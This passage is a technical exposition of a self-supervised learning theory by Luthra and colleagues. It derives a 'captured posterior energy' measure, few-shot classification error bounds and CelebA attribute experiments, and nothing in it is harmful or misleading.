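Luthra and colleagues measure this directly. Let a task have two equally common classes, labelled Y = 1 and Y = −1, and let

$$\eta(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$$

be the best guess of the label from one view. If a view has a 90% chance of showing a smiling face, η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The captured posterior energy B is the mean square of the best approximation to η that a linear combination of the features can provide. It runs from 0, when the features are useless for a linear classifier, to 1, when they determine the label exactly.

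For whitened features, B is the sum of the squared correlations between the label and each feature. Three features with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 give B = 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.90. For the ideal encoder, we can take the features to be the first r eigenfunctions, so B measures how much of the task lies on the most stable functions. In the four-view graph, an encoder with one feature has B = 1 for the real classes. If the task instead puts A₁ and B₁ in one class and A₂ and B₂ in the other, B is 0.

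B determines the geometry of the features exactly. Whitening gives the features a total variance of 1 along any line. The two class means lie √B on either side of the origin, so they account for a variance of B along the line between them. The average variance within the classes along this line is the remaining 1 − B. Dividing the sum for the two classes, 2(1 − B), by the squared distance between the means, 4B, gives

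$$\tilde V=\frac{1-B}{2B}.$$

This is twice the value given earlier for the same paper, because it adds the spreads of the two classes instead of averaging them. The same argument applied to all r directions gives the ordinary CDNV,

$$V=\frac{r-B}{2B}.$$

With B = 0.9 and ten features, the directional CDNV is 0.056 and the ordinary one is about 5.1. Even if B were 1, the ordinary CDNV would be 4.5, because whitening keeps the variance in the other nine directions.

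### How many labels this guarantees

With m labels per class, Luthra and colleagues prove that the error of the nearest-centroid classifier is at most

$$1-B+\frac{r-B}{m}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}.$$

The first term is the information the features do not capture. The second comes from errors in estimating the class means, and the third bounds the chance that the estimated line between the means points the wrong way. The table uses B = 0.9 and r = 10, and compares the bound with the approximate error if both classes were Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

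| Labels per class | Upper bound on error | Error for Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 925% | 37% |
| 5 | 193% | 20% |
| 20 | 56% | 6% |
| 100 | 19% | 0.7% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 0.1% |

The guarantee is weakest when labels are fewest, and the error bound drops below 50% only at 23 labels per class. This is largely because the bound is loose, but the Gaussian column shows that estimating the means is also hard. Five labels give an error of 20% even though the features capture nine-tenths of the task.

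Using fewer features can help. Suppose one of the ten features has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and we drop the other nine. B falls to 0.64, but with five labels per class the bound falls from 193% to 49%, because there is much less irrelevant variation to average out. The best number of features therefore depends on the number of labels.

The same trade-off appears in real data. For an encoder trained on photographs of faces, the bound for telling men from women is 49.0% with one label per class, 25.3% with five and 19.0% with 100, if the number of features is chosen separately for each number of labels. Three earlier bounds stayed above 200% for this task, even with 500 labels per class. But they used the full set of features without whitening, so some of the improvement comes from changing the features.

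With one label, the formula gives at least 100% for two or more features, so the 49.0% must come from a single feature with B of about 0.81. This means one stable function, found without labels, captured most of this distinction. But finding the best number of features for a task requires knowing B, and five labels per class are too few to estimate it reliably.

### Forty tasks on the same faces

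The photographs came from CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. Luthra and colleagues trained two encoders on these faces, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, a method that whitens features during training. They also tested VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA encoders pretrained on ImageNet. For each encoder, they used unlabelled pairs of views to find the r most stable directions among its features, then whitened them.

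The features captured some attributes much better than others. For the easiest, B approached 1 with a moderate number of features, while the average over all 40 attributes was clearly lower. The pretrained encoders captured more than untrained ones over a wide range of r. Pretraining therefore made some distinctions between faces much easier to learn than others, even though all 40 attributes used the same photographs.

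Luthra and colleagues tested the formula for directional CDNV by estimating B on half of the training photographs and measuring the directional CDNV on the other half. The predicted and measured values agreed closely over a more than hundredfold range. This agreement confirms that B can be estimated reliably from a large labelled sample, but it is not strong evidence about pretraining, because the formula is an identity that holds for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network.

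The few-shot results depend on more than this identity. With the number of features fixed, attributes with a higher B had lower nearest-centroid error, and more labels reduced the error further. The measured error stayed below the bound in every setting tested. B is therefore useful for ranking tasks, even where the bound is too loose to predict accuracy.

They also looked at three attributes at a time. If an encoder captures three unrelated tasks well, the average features of the eight possible label combinations should form the corners of a rectangular box, with sides of length 2√B. Across 1,646 sets of three attributes, the corners were closer to the predicted positions when the average B was higher.

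Finally, Luthra and colleagues tested whether the stable directions contain the information needed for the tasks. They set a cut-off for stability without using labels, then compared the B of the retained directions with the B of all the features. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the median difference across attributes was less than 0.05. The cut-off kept only 263 of the I-JEPA encoder's 1,280 directions. For the two encoders trained on faces, the two B values matched almost exactly, as expected, because the cut-off removed very little.

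This shows that most of the usable label information lay in directions that stay fairly stable between views. But the test covered only features that each encoder had already learned, so it doesn't show that training had found the most stable functions of the photographs themselves. In addition, the test used crops and colour changes, whereas I-JEPA had trained on masked images. And 263 directions are too many for the few-shot guarantee, because with B = 0.9 the bound would fall below 50% only with more than 650 labels per class.

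### Why human labels should match stable functions

The operator combines several explanations in one calculation. It includes the invariance account because a property that augmentation changes at random has a low eigenvalue. It also includes the overlap account, since functions that separate different dogs become less stable when views of those dogs overlap. B then converts the remaining functions into the geometry that a few-shot classifier needs.

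This calculation leaves out the network's architecture. When the training images have disjoint views, all functions that depend only on the source image have an eigenvalue of 1, so the operator cannot rank them. Which of these functions are chosen then depends on which ones the network learns easily, as in the theories of HaoChen and Ma and of Cabannes and colleagues.

Zhai and colleagues list the effect of architecture as an open problem for their theory. They also note that gradient descent often keeps oscillating instead of settling at the minimum the theory describes, and that the data for a later task usually differ from the pretraining data.

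An inequality from Johnson and colleagues partly explains why the labels people care about should lie on the most stable functions. If someone can guess a label from one view with a mean squared error of e, the mean squared change in the best guess between views is at most 2e. A label that is easy to recognise in every view must therefore be fairly stable.

Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Suppose e is 0.05, so the squared change is at most 0.1. The share of the best guess that lies outside the first r functions is then at most

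$$\frac{0.1}{2-2\lambda_{r+1}}.$$

If λ_{r+1} is 0.5, at most 0.1 is missing, so the encoder must keep most of the task. If λ_{r+1} is 0.99, the limit is 5, which is too large to be informative. Thousands of other functions, such as one that identifies the camera or the background, could then be as stable as the label and fill all the available features.

The CelebA results show that many human labels lie largely on stable functions, but Luthra and colleagues needed tens of thousands of labelled photographs to measure this. Although the theory can explain why a high B makes a task easy to learn from a few labels, it cannot yet predict from the photographs and augmentations alone which tasks will have a high B.
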